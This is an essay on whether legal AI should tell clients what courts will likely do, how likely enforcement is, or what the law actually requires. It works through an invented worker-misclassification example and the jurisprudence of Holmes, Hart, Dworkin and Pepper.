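# Should Legal AI Advise on What Courts Will Do or on What the Law Requires?

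## Two kinds of legal advice and how legal AI produces them

Legal advice can tell a client what the law requires of them or what is likely to happen to them if they act in a certain way. Lawyers give both kinds of advice, often in the same letter. So does legal AI, which here means any AI system that answers legal questions, from the research tools that vendors sell to law firms to the general chatbots that the public uses. Often the two answers agree, and nobody needs to ask which one they got. They conflict in the following case, which uses invented figures.

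A firm would save $50,000 by treating a group of workers as independent contractors instead of employees. The workers are employees on the best reading of the statute. There is a 5% chance that an inspector investigates. If one does, there is a 60% chance that a court rules against the firm, which would then owe a $400,000 penalty.

The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.60 × $400,000, or $12,000. Subtracting this from the saving leaves the firm $38,000 better off on average if it goes ahead, so advice based on consequences alone favours doing so. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences the law will impose on him, and this is advice for such a person. Advice on duty is that the firm must treat the workers as employees.

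The sum is not close, either. If the firm were certain to lose in court, the expected penalty would still be only $20,000. The chance of inspection would have to pass about 21%, or the penalty about $1.67 million, before going ahead stopped paying. The firm could hire the best employment lawyer in the country to sharpen the 60% and the advice on consequences would stay the same. (The sum also leaves out legal fees, damage to the firm's name and any dislike of risk, and it gives no weight to the workers, who probably bear much of the cost of that $50,000 saving.)

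### Best reading, court forecast and enforcement odds

The advice on consequences mixes two largely unrelated estimates. The 60% is a court forecast, an estimate of how a court would rule if the matter reached it. The 5% is the enforcement odds, the chance that anyone detects the breach and pursues it. The best reading is the most defensible account of what the law requires, given its text, precedents and purposes. These are three separate answers, and a client who asks "can we treat them as contractors?" could want any of them.

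A court forecast may stand at 60% even when the best reading is that the workers are employees, because evidence may be patchy, judges may disagree about the test, or they may take shortcuts. *Decisional Shortcuts and Selection Effects* (Alexander and Feizollahi, 2020), a study funded by the US Department of Labor, examined 747 opinions in which federal district judges had to say, without a full trial, whether a worker was an employee or a contractor. The judges found contractor status in 38% of them. The worker's occupation strongly predicted the result, and the study suggests that judges may use occupation as a stand-in because the law defines "employee" so poorly. A good court forecast has to take that habit into account, but a best reading should consider occupation only if it is part of the legal test.

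According to the same study, lawyers watch which claims succeed and choose their next cases accordingly, so certain occupations come up in court repeatedly. A forecast based on past cases therefore applies to the kind of worker whose case tends to reach court, and the firm's workers may be different.

Enforcement odds come from somewhere else entirely, and for wage law there are real figures. The economist Anna Stansbury compiled what US and UK employers pay when the authorities catch them underpaying the minimum wage. Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, uses a simple rule: a firm that cares only about money will comply if

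λ > 1/k

where λ is the probability of detection and k is the cost on detection, as a multiple of the wages it owes. Putting the invented firm's $50,000 saving in place of the wages owed makes k equal to 8, so it would need to expect at least a 12.5% chance of being caught and losing. Its actual chance is 3%.

Real employers face much smaller multiples. Stansbury calculates that a typical US firm would have to expect a 47% to 83% chance of detection by the Department of Labor before compliance paid, which implies a k of roughly 1.2 to 2.1. Of the federal cases concluded since 2005 in which an employer owed back wages, 160,992 in all, only 6.5% also led to a civil penalty. Stansbury's business school, MIT Sloan, reports her estimate of λ for fast food, a sector that inspectors often target, as about a 1.4% chance that a firm gets caught in any given year. These figures concern minimum wage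 and overtime violations, not the misclassification of workers, but they suggest that the invented case, with its 5% and its $400,000, if anything overstates the pressure on a real firm to comply. Some employers do seem to weigh the likely penalties, since studies of US states that Stansbury cites found fewer violations where penalties were higher.

### What each component of legal AI supplies

Most legal AI now starts from a language model. During training, the model predicts a word withheld from a passage of text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. This process is repeated over an enormous quantity of writing. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023) describes the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models. Its central mechanism, attention, weighs every other word in a passage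 by its relevance to a given word, however far apart they are. That helps with legal prose, where a definition may appear pages away from the clause it governs.

A model of this kind produces the kind of text people write about law, and most of that writing (judgments, textbooks, official guidance) sets out what the law requires. Asked about the contractors, it will probably list the tests for employment and apply them one by one. The result has the form of a best reading, but whether it is one is disputed. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, the legal scholar Pauline McBride argues that such systems only produce text that resembles legal reasoning, because they have no sense of overarching principles and their training data have no hierarchy. McBride is answering Eugene Volokh, who judges such systems by the quality of their output, whatever the process behind it. Volokh's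 test is more practical for a client with a question about contractors, though somebody has to be able to judge the output.

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's unreliable memory. Before the model writes its answer, a search program finds the most relevant statutes and cases in a collection and gives them to the model. Queen's University in Canada, whose researchers built one such system, compares it to a search engine that generates tailored responses instead of listing links.

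Lee, On and colleagues (2025) measured how much retrieval helps in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, using a test built from 24,406 Korean judgments in civil and administrative cases. The model receives the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and give reasons. Five of the ten points are for the right order, two for raising the issues that the court dealt with, and three for reaching the court's conclusion on each. In an insurance case, for instance, the issues might include whether a death was sudden and whether its cause was external. The researchers gave a small model ten retrieved statutes and leading cases per problem, and its score rose by about 0.4 points, with gains on all three parts. Retrieval strengthens whichever kind of answer the collection supports, and a collection of statutes and precedents mainly supports answers about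 the best reading of the law. Estimating the odds of enforcement would require inspection records, which legal databases are not designed to hold.

Classifiers are older and narrower. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a legal one is trained on the facts and results of past cases. Given new facts, it returns a probability for each result, such as "employee, 60%". The idea goes back at least to 1974, when, as McBride notes, Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments. Worker status has become a common subject. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, argues that existing AI can predict with "relatively high accuracy" whether a court would find a worker to be an employee. The software company Blue J sells tax advisers a tool for making this prediction. According to the company's *Worker Classification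 in the Gig Economy*, advisers can also change the facts and see how much the prediction changes.

A classifier supplies only a court forecast. McBride quotes the observation that a machine-learned decision has "the pool of previous decisions as the point of departure", whereas a judge would begin from the legal rule. The forecast also comes without a justification, so the client cannot check whether the law supports it. A classifier trained on judgments cannot estimate the odds of enforcement either, because a firm that no inspector visits leaves no judgment to train on.

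The last component is reinforcement learning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines it as training that improves a model by rewarding outputs that meet an objective and penalising the rest. The model produces many outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward determines which of the three answers training favours, and builders have tried several rewards.

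The simplest reward is for matching the court's order, which trains a model to forecast what courts will do. Lee and colleagues instead rewarded their small model on the whole ten-point score, which includes reasoning. After training, the model was right more often about the order and about the issues it raised, but it raised fewer issues. The researchers link this to a pattern they had found in models' answers, in which a wrong conclusion on a sub-issue harms the conclusion on the larger issue more than omitting the sub-issue does. The trained model therefore probably keeps to the straightforward points. This may not matter to a client who wants only a forecast, but it should matter to one who wants to know their duties, since a subtle point may be the one that binds them.

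Even the fuller reward measures agreement with a court, because the list of issues and the correct conclusions both come from the judgment. This hardly matters in the Korean data, since the researchers kept only cases in which the law determines the order and dropped those that depend on a judge's discretion. Where courts have more discretion, a model could receive the full reward for reproducing a court's departure from the best reading of the law.

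Other rewards don't use the case result. *LexReward* (2026) grades an answer on its style, its handling of elements such as facts and statutes, and the order and completeness of its reasoning. *Closing the Loop* has the model translate law into formal code, which a checking program then tests against examples from legal commentary. Both come closer to rewarding the best reading of the law, if the grader measures legal quality rather than surface features. *Better Call Reward* (2026) warns that counting citations and Latin terms rewards a model for "looking lawyerly". A builder could also reward a model for the money the client keeps. That would be outcome optimisation, which trains a system to find the advice with the best result for the client, whereas outcome prediction scores it on how accurately it forecasts case results. On the contractor question, training a model to maximise the client's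 money would favour recommending the course worth $38,000.

### Who asks, and what they need

*Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 firms in which 94% were using or exploring generative AI. The most common product was Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot, at 76%. Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude and the specialist legal products CoCounsel and Harvey were each at 43% or 44%. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use the general-purpose ChatGPT and 30% use the specialist products Westlaw or CoCounsel, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys’ AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026). Everlaw, which sells generative AI software for legal work, surveyed 300 US in-house legal professionals for its *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), and 86% said their teams use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% a year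 earlier.

People without a lawyer also use AI for legal questions. In the US, 24% of adults have done so, according to the *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) from Clio, another vendor. The best evidence of what they ask comes from Britain, in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the past two years. About one in six of those 1,428 had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 shared their conversations, which included questions about dismissal and employment rights. Few of the chatbot users (6%) relied on the chatbot alone, but as a group they were less likely than other people with disputes to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

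These users can receive the same answer but need different things from it. Suppose a system answers the contractor question with the 60% estimate. A lawyer negotiating a settlement after an inspection needs that number, because a bare statement that the workers are employees would lead the lawyer to concede too much. A manager deciding how to hire people next month learns from the estimate only that the point is arguable, and could mistake that for permission.

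For one of the workers, the chance of winning is 60%. The 5% figure is almost useless to that worker, because employees in both the US and the UK can bring their own claims, so whether anyone enforces the law depends partly on what the worker does next. A worker who hears that there is a 3% chance of the firm ever paying might drop a good claim because of a figure calculated for the firm.

Some tools are designed for both workers and employers. The Law of Work, a Canadian website, describes MyOpenCourt, a free service that helps them find out whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. Davidov proposes that the state use such forecasts too. Employers would need authorisation before engaging anyone as a contractor, and an automated system would grant or refuse it based on the probability that a court would consider the worker an employee. In the invented case, this would remove the 5%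 from the calculation, because the check would come before the hiring.

General chatbots have no such fixed audience. ChatGPT answers both Texas attorneys and members of the public, and unless users explain what they need, the model has little information to distinguish a general counsel who wants a risk estimate from a café owner who wants to know the rules. An experienced lawyer can see that a forecast of what a court will do is not a best reading of the law and ask again, but a lay user may not know that there was more than one question. Outside rules offer little help so far. In England and Wales, a review by the Legal Services Board, the oversight regulator for legal services, found almost no standards written specifically for legal AI that consumers use, according to the Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

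## Holmes, Hart and whether law is a prediction

An adviser who answers the contractor question with "60%" may think the number is the law on that question, and that a client who still asks what the law requires has misunderstood. Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, made the classic argument for this view in January 1897. He spoke at the opening of a new building for the Boston University School of Law, to students who would soon advise clients.

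### The argument of the speech

Holmes, in *The Path of the Law*, started from the reason people pay lawyers. Judges command the force of the state in certain cases, and people want to know when they risk running into something so much stronger than themselves. The object of legal study is therefore "the prediction of the incidence of the public force". Statutes, treatises and six centuries of reported cases are the material for it, and general rules exist to make the predictions easier to remember. A lawyer leaves out the fact that a client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because the court will do the same thing whatever he had on his head. (A classifier trained on case results would use the hat if hats happened to correlate with results.)

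Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious", a view known as the prediction theory. On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or failing to do certain things. Holmes objected to treating the duty as existing first, with the penalty added afterwards.

Holmes tests the idea that law is a prediction by imagining a bad man, who has as much reason as a good man to learn the law because he also wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. The law's moral vocabulary means nothing to him. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. He also sees none between taking property as a statute permits and taking it wrongfully when the owner can't get it back, since in both cases he pays the fair value and no more. Beyond the payment, Holmes could think of only two disadvantages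 that the law attaches to conduct because it is wrong. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who has paid all the damages cannot recover a share from the other wrongdoers. He thought the law could drop both doctrines without much disturbance.

Holmes applied the same test to promises. He argued that the duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it, and nothing else. He knew that this view "stinks in the nostrils" of people who want more ethics in the law. He made an exception for the few cases in which a court orders someone to act and jails them if they refuse. He thought the word "duty" made sense in those cases, but he would not build a general theory on them.

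Holmes's argument has a gap when applied to the contractor case. The bad man would want the whole calculation, including the 5% chance of an inspection. Holmes's definition refers only to what courts will do, which suggests using only the 60% forecast of the court's ruling. He did not separate the court forecast from the odds of enforcement, and one of his examples suggests including both. He had once heard a professor say that a German population would rise up if anyone added two cents to the price of a glass of beer. Holmes said a statute that did so would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it. But if a statute that cannot be enforced is empty, then one with a 5% chance of inspection is presumably mostly empty, and the minimum wage is barely law in any sector that inspectors seldom visit, a conclusion few lawyers would accept.

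### A definition, a method or a way of separating law from morals

Readers have taken the speech in at least three ways, and each has a different consequence for legal AI.

Some read Holmes's prediction theory as a definition of law. *The Descending Trail* (1997) treats the speech as the polished expression of "Holmesian positivism" and lists the prediction theory first among its four main ideas. (Positivism is the view that one can say what the law is without deciding what it morally ought to be.) The phrase "what I mean by the law" does sound like a definition. If it is one, a system that forecasts courts perfectly has captured all of the law, and a user who asks it for the best reading is asking for something that doesn't exist.

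Holmes can also be read as teaching a method for practising lawyers. He told his audience that he was laying down principles for people who wanted to use the law as "the instrument of their business" and to "prophesy in their turn". Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, connects Holmes's jurisprudence to his ideas about law practice, and argues that later generations read their own positivist and realist views back into the speech. He also thinks that Holmes's liking for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. That would explain why his professional advice sounded like a general theory of law. A forecasting tool for lawyers fits this reading, which doesn't rule out other kinds of legal answer.

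*Holmes on Law and Morality* offers another reading, in which the bad man is roughly a heuristic, a temporary device for keeping law and morals apart. Holmes asked his listeners to imagine themselves indifferent to greater things "for the moment", and he called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". He worried that moral words cause legal mistakes. He told of a parson who preached that a man had helped to torture a saint and then died in torment. The man was alive and in the congregation, and he sued. The judge told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had told the story innocently, without malice. By Holmes's time a person could be liable for a plainly harmful false statement without any ill will, though lawyers still used the word "malicious". A chatbot makes the same mistake if it answers a question about dismissal by discussing whether the employer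 was unfair in the ordinary sense, when the statute gives "unfair" a technical meaning. It can avoid the mistake by attending to what the legal words mean, without making any prediction.

The speech supports all three readings, and Holmes probably never had to choose among them. Most of it fits the method and device readings better than the definition reading, which depends on a handful of famous sentences and is hard to reconcile with what he went on to tell judges to do.

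### What the realists took from it

In the second half of the speech, Holmes attacked the belief that logic is the only force at work in the law. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he said. Behind the logic, he argued, is a judgment about which social interests matter more, and judges often make it unconsciously. He suspected that fear of socialism had influenced decisions in England and America without the judges noticing. Employers were liable to injured workers only for negligence, yet juries generally found for the worker if a judge let the case reach them, so a forecast based on the rule alone would often have been wrong. Holmes expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

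The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s developed this part of Holmes's view. Realists hold that factors besides rules and precedent influence judges' decisions, which formalists deny. Jerome Frank, who called Holmes "the completely adult jurist", regarded a lawyer's opinion on an undecided matter as a guess about what a court would do. Karl Llewellyn told law students that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. If the realists were right, a good forecast has to draw on whatever influences judges, whether or not it appears in a statute. Researchers have since run experiments to find out how far judges depart from the rules. A milder realism has become common. Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, says that most legal theorists now accept that legal sources often leave more than one interpretation open.

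*On the Path to AI* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) compares the shift Holmes led in law to one in computer science, from older programs that deduced results from formulae to machine learning, which makes inductive predictions from datasets. The comparison suits a classifier of worker status well. The classifier will learn that judges rely on a worker's occupation, as Alexander and Feizollahi found, without anyone having to decide whether judges should.

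### Hart's objections

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and his objections are still the standard ones. They vary in strength, depending largely on whether they are applied to Holmes's definition of law or to his method.

One objection to defining law as a prediction of what courts will do is that a judge cannot be predicting his own ruling. The judge in the contractor case has to decide whether the workers are employees, and a forecast of that decision doesn't help the person making it. In Davis's summary, the inquiry "seems hopelessly circular", and a judge who attempted it would be doing the job badly. The natural reply is that Holmes was describing a lawyer's work, and that he told judges to weigh "considerations of social advantage" openly. This reply successfully defends prediction as a method for lawyers. It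 is a weaker defence of the definition, because judges also claim to apply the law, and what they apply can't be a forecast. A trial judge could forecast the appeal court's ruling instead, but Davis doubts that this would fulfil the judge's duty, and the highest court has no court above it to forecast.

Hart considered another objection more fundamental. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he describes a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. The victim "was obliged" to pay, because he feared what would happen otherwise, but nobody would say that he "had an obligation" to. A threat and a likely harm don't create a duty, because a duty requires a rule. Where there is a rule, breaking it is a reason for punishment as well as a sign that punishment may follow.

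Hart illustrates the difference with a traffic light. Someone who watches a junction for long enough can predict that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, just as one can predict rain from clouds. The drivers treat the red light as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. They take what Hart calls the internal point of view, which means they treat the rule as a standard to follow and as a ground for criticising people who don't. The watcher's account is accurate but omits how the drivers regard the rule.

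A defender of Holmes can answer that the bad man needs only the forecast. Hart partly concedes this, saying that the external view may "very nearly reproduce" how rules work in the lives of people who reject them. But everyone else in the contractor dispute needs more. The workers' lawyer cannot win by telling the judge that the workers have a 60% chance of winning. The lawyer has to argue from the statute, and the judge has to give reasons based on it. The 60% chance exists only because judges treat the statute as a reason, a practice that a pure forecaster could not describe.

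Hart's simplest objection is that people can have a legal duty even when they will escape punishment for breaking it. Suppose a man has a duty to report for military service but has fled the country, or has bribed the police or the court, so he has no chance of being punished. If "he has a duty" meant "he will probably suffer", saying that he has a duty but will not suffer would be a contradiction. Yet people often say such things and are understood. The invented firm, with its 3% chance of ever paying, is nearly in this position.

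The best reply is to make the prediction conditional, so that a duty is what a court would enforce if the case came before it. This accounts for the man who fled, and it improves on the beer example by removing the odds of enforcement from the definition. It fails for the man who bribed the court, because that court would let him off. Specifying an honest court would make the definition circular, because an honest court here means one that follows the law, and the definition was supposed to explain what the law is. Hart grants that talk of duties would have little point in a society where sanctions hardly ever followed, but he claims that in a single case someone can have a duty without being likely to face a penalty.

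Hart also asks why legal theory should concentrate on the bad man when it could attend equally to the "puzzled man" or "ignorant man", who is willing to do what the law requires "if only he can be told what it is". The café owner who asks a chatbot about hiring rules may well be such a person. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer suggested that Hart's focus would look odd if research showed that most people resemble the bad man. Dworkin (2006), in *Hart and the Concepts of Law*, replied that Hart was asking how to decide what the law permits or requires, which is a conceptual question that such research could not affect. Dworkin seems right about the philosophy, but how many people resemble the bad man still matters to someone designing an advice tool, because it affects which answer most users need.

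A better defence of Holmes is that the puzzled man sometimes needs a forecast too. Holmes imagined a contract to deliver a lecture, with no date specified. One party thought it meant within a week and the other thought it meant whenever he was ready. A court would say "within a reasonable time", which neither of them had in mind. A lecturer who wants to keep the contract has to find out how a court would read it. But this defence works because the forecast is nearly certain. A 60% chance that a court would class workers as employees gives a puzzled employer nothing to act on, since the employer cannot treat them as 60% employees.

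Hart's remaining complaint is that the theory undervalues how law guides and plans life outside court. People use it to make wills, marry, sign contracts and run companies, mostly without a dispute. He compares treating all legal rules as directed at officials with saying that the rules of a game are "really" directions to the umpire and the scorer. This is perhaps his weakest objection to Holmes's account of legal advice, since Holmes said at the outset that lawyers advise people so as "to keep them out of court". A solicitor who forecasts that a court would reject an unwitnessed will gives the client the same practical instruction as one who states the rule about witnesses. The objection is stronger against Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do when it concerns the rules that create the courts. *The Variety of Laws*, an earlier chapter of Hart's book, gives as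 examples the rules on which cases a judge may try, how judges are appointed and how long they serve. Nobody can forecast what "the courts" will do without first using those rules to tell who is a judge.

Hart's objections therefore seriously weaken the definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do, though they leave the lawyer's method of predicting decisions mostly intact. A forecast can be excellent advice about what a court will do, but the legal question the court has to answer cannot be a question about what it will decide.

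### Dworkin and the disputed case

Hart and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave different accounts of what a statement of law is, if not a forecast. For Hart, a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the accepted test for what counts as law, such as enactment by a legislature. A lawyer can often apply that test and report the result without making a moral judgment. Dworkin thought this left out what lawyers do when they disagree. He saw a statement of law as an interpretive judgment with two parts, which Davis describes as "fit" and "justification". A reading has to fit the existing statutes and decisions and show them in a morally attractive light.

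Suppose that two tests of worker status fit past rulings fairly well. One is whether the firm controls how the work is done, and the other is whether the worker depends on the firm for a living. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would then ask which test makes better sense of having employment protection at all, and would probably consider its purpose. His conclusion could be right even if most other judges would rule the other way. A best reading is close to what Dworkin had in mind because it takes account of purposes, though a follower of Hart could accept one in the many cases where the sources are clear.

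Holmes would have disagreed with Dworkin, because he thought a decision on a question like this can only embody "the preference of a given body in a given time and place". If Dworkin is right, the 60% is the chance that the firm will come before a judge who gets the answer right. If Holmes is right, the question has no right answer, and where settled law doesn't decide it, the forecast is the only information there is. Philosophers have not resolved this disagreement, but lawyers still have to advise their clients.

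### What the theories imply for a machine that predicts well

A classifier trained only on facts and results is like the person watching the traffic light. Its forecasts may be very accurate, but they can't express the idea that the firm ought to comply. A language model is harder to classify. Hart also describes an observer who doesn't accept a group's rules but reports that the group accepts them and explains how its members use them. An English lawyer who explains French law to a client does something similar. A model's answer about the contractors has the form of such a report, and the puzzled man can act on it if it is accurate. Hart's theory does not seem to require the adviser to share the internal point of view, only to be able to describe it.

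On Dworkin's theory, someone must also judge which reading justifies the law best in a disputed case. Davis builds his argument about AI on this point. He proposes "Legal Dualism", the view that the right account of law depends on the interpreter's purpose. Someone describing the law, or predicting how others will apply it, can be a positivist and should assign a probability to each reading, as a buyer would when pricing a company's legal risks. Someone who looks to the law for moral guidance usually has to settle on one reading, and Davis thinks this takes moral judgment. He adds the premise that AI cannot make such judgments, and concludes that people should keep this part of the work.

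The argument depends mostly on that last premise, and part of the support for it is out of date. Davis observed in 2018 that AI had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher. Language models now write moral arguments on request, and many of these are competent. Davis could still say that arguing for an end is different from choosing it, and it is an open question whether anything in a model amounts to choosing.

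His point about the data has held up better. Judges' rulings mix moral reasons with caution, mental shortcuts and prejudice, and a system trained on the rulings learns all of these. To extract only the good reasons, it would need an independent way to tell which reasons are good. Choosing the most probable reading doesn't avoid the problem, because trusting the majority is itself a moral choice, and the majority may be wrong in a predictable direction.

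Davis also sees a problem specific to AI lawyers. A judge may dismiss a murder charge for lack of evidence, but that doesn't make murder lawful for anyone who leaves no evidence. Court results depend on the question before the judge and the constraints the judge works under, so an adviser who learns only from results could draw the wrong conclusion about what a client may do. Whether it is ethical to give a client such advice is a separate question, and the legal profession has rules on it.

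The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes a more basic criticism in *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (2021), where "ALI" stands for artificial legal intelligence. She points out that before anyone can count judgments, someone has to decide what to treat as the same thing. In the contractor example, a person must decide whether to record a case as "employee" if it settled halfway through, or if the worker won on holiday pay and lost on overtime. That decision is already a legal judgment, and the statistics depend on it. She adds that such systems have no shared world or form of life, meaning the common practices in which words like "employee" get their meaning.

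McBride, whose work builds on Hildebrandt's, quotes her as saying that autonomy, accountability and justification "all depend on prediction", because people cannot plan or answer for their actions if they have no idea what will follow. But Hildebrandt is concerned about forecasts that acquire legal force. She reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output has legal effect, for instance where a prediction of judgments determines the outcome of a case, or where a contract makes its own validity depend on such a prediction. By this definition, a forecast in a lawyer's memo is not computational law unless something gives it legal effect, such as a court adopting it as the ruling.

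Gerald Postema, a philosopher of law who wrote *Law's Rule* (2022), opposes putting AI in the place of law. In *Threats and challenges to the Rule of Law*, a recent HAPL podcast episode in which another philosopher of law interviews him, he distinguishes legal intelligence from computational intelligence. A lawyer who reasons from earlier cases evaluates them, he says, while a machine counts them. He thinks the machine's result is only correlation, so he won't call it prediction. If machines take over, he expects that officials would no longer exercise judgment or take responsibility for it, the people affected would have no say, and nobody would be accountable. Engineers might explain how a system reached its output, but Postema compares this to explaining why a thermostat malfunctioned.

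Aytekin, in *Deconstructing the Dichotomy*, shares the worry about deliberation and participation but rejects such a sharp division between human and computational reasoning. Drawing on Holmes and on Grant and Wischik, Aytekin argues that machine learning reflects a form of inductive prediction already implicit in legal practice. This is a fair point about lawyers, who have always used past rulings to guess how a court will rule, but it is less convincing about judges, for the reason Hart gave.

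Postema's claim about counting describes a classifier almost exactly, but it is more doubtful for a language model that compares two precedents and explains why one matters more. His point about accountability doesn't depend on how well the machine reasons, because even a flawless system would leave the losing party with no official who had made the decision and could answer for it. But he is criticizing machines that govern. An AI adviser doesn't replace the courts, and a worker who gets bad advice can in principle still sue. In practice many people never go to court, so the adviser's answer is likely to be the only account of the law they get.

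### Judges who consult forecasts of judges

The logical circle that Hart noticed becomes a practical matter when judges consult systems trained on judges' rulings. Chesterman (2022) describes such systems in China, where courts wanted more consistent judgments. Courts had previously relied on review by superiors, which was impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who had heard the case. Software now shows the judge similar cases before the decision and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if the proposed outcome departs significantly from past data. One district of Suzhou has tried a "one-click" process that drafts the grounds of decision, including the sentence. Evidence from elsewhere is more scattered. McBride reports that senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed prediction systems, and Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*,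 notes that judges now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions.

A judge who reads a forecast based on other judges' past rulings isn't trying to predict their own decision, so the strict logical circle is absent. The trouble comes when the new rulings go back into the data. Take a kind of delivery driver who is an employee on the best reading of the statute, and suppose that 70% of judges, relying on a shortcut, would call the driver a contractor. (These figures are invented too.) A system trained on their rulings will forecast "contractor". Now let half of all judges follow the forecast while the other half decide as before. If *p* is the share of judges who would have ruled for contractor status anyway, and *a* is the share who follow the system, the new share of contractor rulings is

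*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*

which here is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 85%. After retraining, the system reports 85%. Its accuracy has also risen from 70% to 85%, because half of the judges are now doing what it forecast, although it has learned nothing more about employment law. If every judge followed it, the figure would reach 100%, and the rulings of the 30% who had read the statute correctly would have no successors in the data.

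If 70% of judges had been right, the loop would have removed errors, and courts would have treated drivers in identical positions more alike, which has some value. The loop strengthens whatever the majority was already doing, and it contains no check on whether the majority is right. Davis also expects that if machines replaced judges entirely, the human rulings they learned from would become less and less relevant to new cases.

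Judges have always looked to earlier decisions, but a precedent normally comes with reasons. A later judge can read them, find that they don't apply to delivery drivers or no longer make sense, and say so. A warning that a ruling is statistically abnormal comes without reasons for the judge to examine. Although Holmes defined law as prediction, he did not want judges to decide by it, and he would probably have disliked such a warning as much as Hart would have. He thought it "revolting" that a rule should survive from "blind imitation of the past" after the grounds for it had vanished, and he wanted judges to state the social ends their rules served.

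A version of this loop can occur even if no judge consults a forecasting tool. McBride argues that systems which only advise still affect the law, because they influence which arguments lawyers make and what their clients do. If lawyers learn from a forecasting tool that drivers lose 70% of the time, fewer drivers will sue, and the appeal that might have corrected the shortcut may never happen.

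## What a lawyer owes a client who asks about the odds

Suppose the manager of the invented firm asks its lawyer how often inspectors check whether a company's contractors are really employees. The lawyer knows the figure is about 5% and suspects the manager will go ahead after hearing it. Legal scholars have argued for decades about what the lawyer should do next, and the profession's rules settle part of the argument. People ask legal AI the same question, often when they have no lawyer.

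### Pepper's case for telling the client

In *Counseling at the Limits of the Law* (1995), Stephen Pepper, a law professor at the University of Denver, made one of the fullest cases for answering. He starts from the idea that law is public. People cannot follow rules they cannot learn, and much modern law is too complicated to learn without a lawyer. A lawyer who holds some of it back is therefore deciding which parts of the law a citizen gets to know. Pepper thinks secret law is incompatible with treating citizens as free and equal. He also values the client's autonomy, and thinks the client should normally make the decision because it concerns the client's life or business.

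His other argument is about equality. A large company with an experienced legal department already knows how rarely inspectors come, but its smaller competitor may not. If lawyers keep quiet about enforcement, the smaller company in practice obeys a stricter law than its rival.

These arguments apply easily to statutes but less easily to inspection rates. Pepper answers that American lawyers learn to see what officials do as part of the law, a legacy of the realists. He imagines a rural factory that discharges ammonia into a river. The written limit is 0.050 grams per litre, but the factory's lawyer has heard informally that the agency ignores anything up to 0.075, rarely inspects rural sites and usually gives a warning first. It matters why inspectors stay away, though lawyers often cannot find out. If the reason is that pollution does little harm there, the agency has arguably relaxed the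 rule on purpose, and the client should know. But if the agency is just short of money, the rule is unchanged and the lawyer is only telling the client how easy it is to break.

The low inspection rates that Stansbury reports for wage law don't imply that anyone has decided underpayment is harmless. But a legislature that underfunds an inspectorate for decades has made some kind of choice, and Pepper acknowledges that budgets can be policy.

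He also admits that telling clients has a drawback. Once people treat a law as a price, discounted by the chance of having to pay it, the written rule loses force and the state has to spend much more to get the same result. So he proposes only a presumption in favour of telling the client, and considers seven distinctions that might rebut it. They give mixed results when applied to the contractors.

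| Pepper's distinction | The contractor case |
|---|---|
| Law in use, or law that officials have abandoned | In use: inspectors do visit, though rarely |
| Crime, or civil wrong | Usually civil, but a wilful breach can be a crime |
| Substance of the law, or its enforcement | The 5% concerns enforcement only |
| Public information, or private | Published inspection rates are public; a tip about next month's visits is private |
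| Wrong in itself, or wrong only because the law forbids it | Arguable, since the workers lose money the law says they should have |
| Client raised the subject, or lawyer did | The manager asked |
| Client likely to use the answer to break the law, or unlikely | Fairly likely, with $38,000 to gain |

Pepper finds that no single distinction decides more than the extreme cases. The line between law and enforcement looks the most promising at first, because it would stop a lawyer from telling a burglar how often the police patrol a street. But a lawyer can't explain a contract without saying what happens if someone breaks it, and bankruptcy law consists largely of procedures for enforcing debts or cancelling them. Pepper therefore considers a narrower version. The lawyer could explain how officials and courts would treat the facts, but not how likely anyone is to discover them. Applied to the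 contractors, this version would permit the 60% court forecast and prohibit the 5% enforcement odds. Pepper thinks that lawyers could work with it, although it would have banned advice about audit rates that tax lawyers routinely gave when he wrote. (Tax practice now has its own rule on audit odds.)

He proposes only one firm prohibition, for extreme cases. A lawyer should withhold legal information if the client will probably use it for conduct that the law clearly forbids and society clearly regards as a serious moral wrong. The burglar falls under this rule. A factory that discharges 0.060 grams of ammonia probably doesn't, and the contractor case lies between them.

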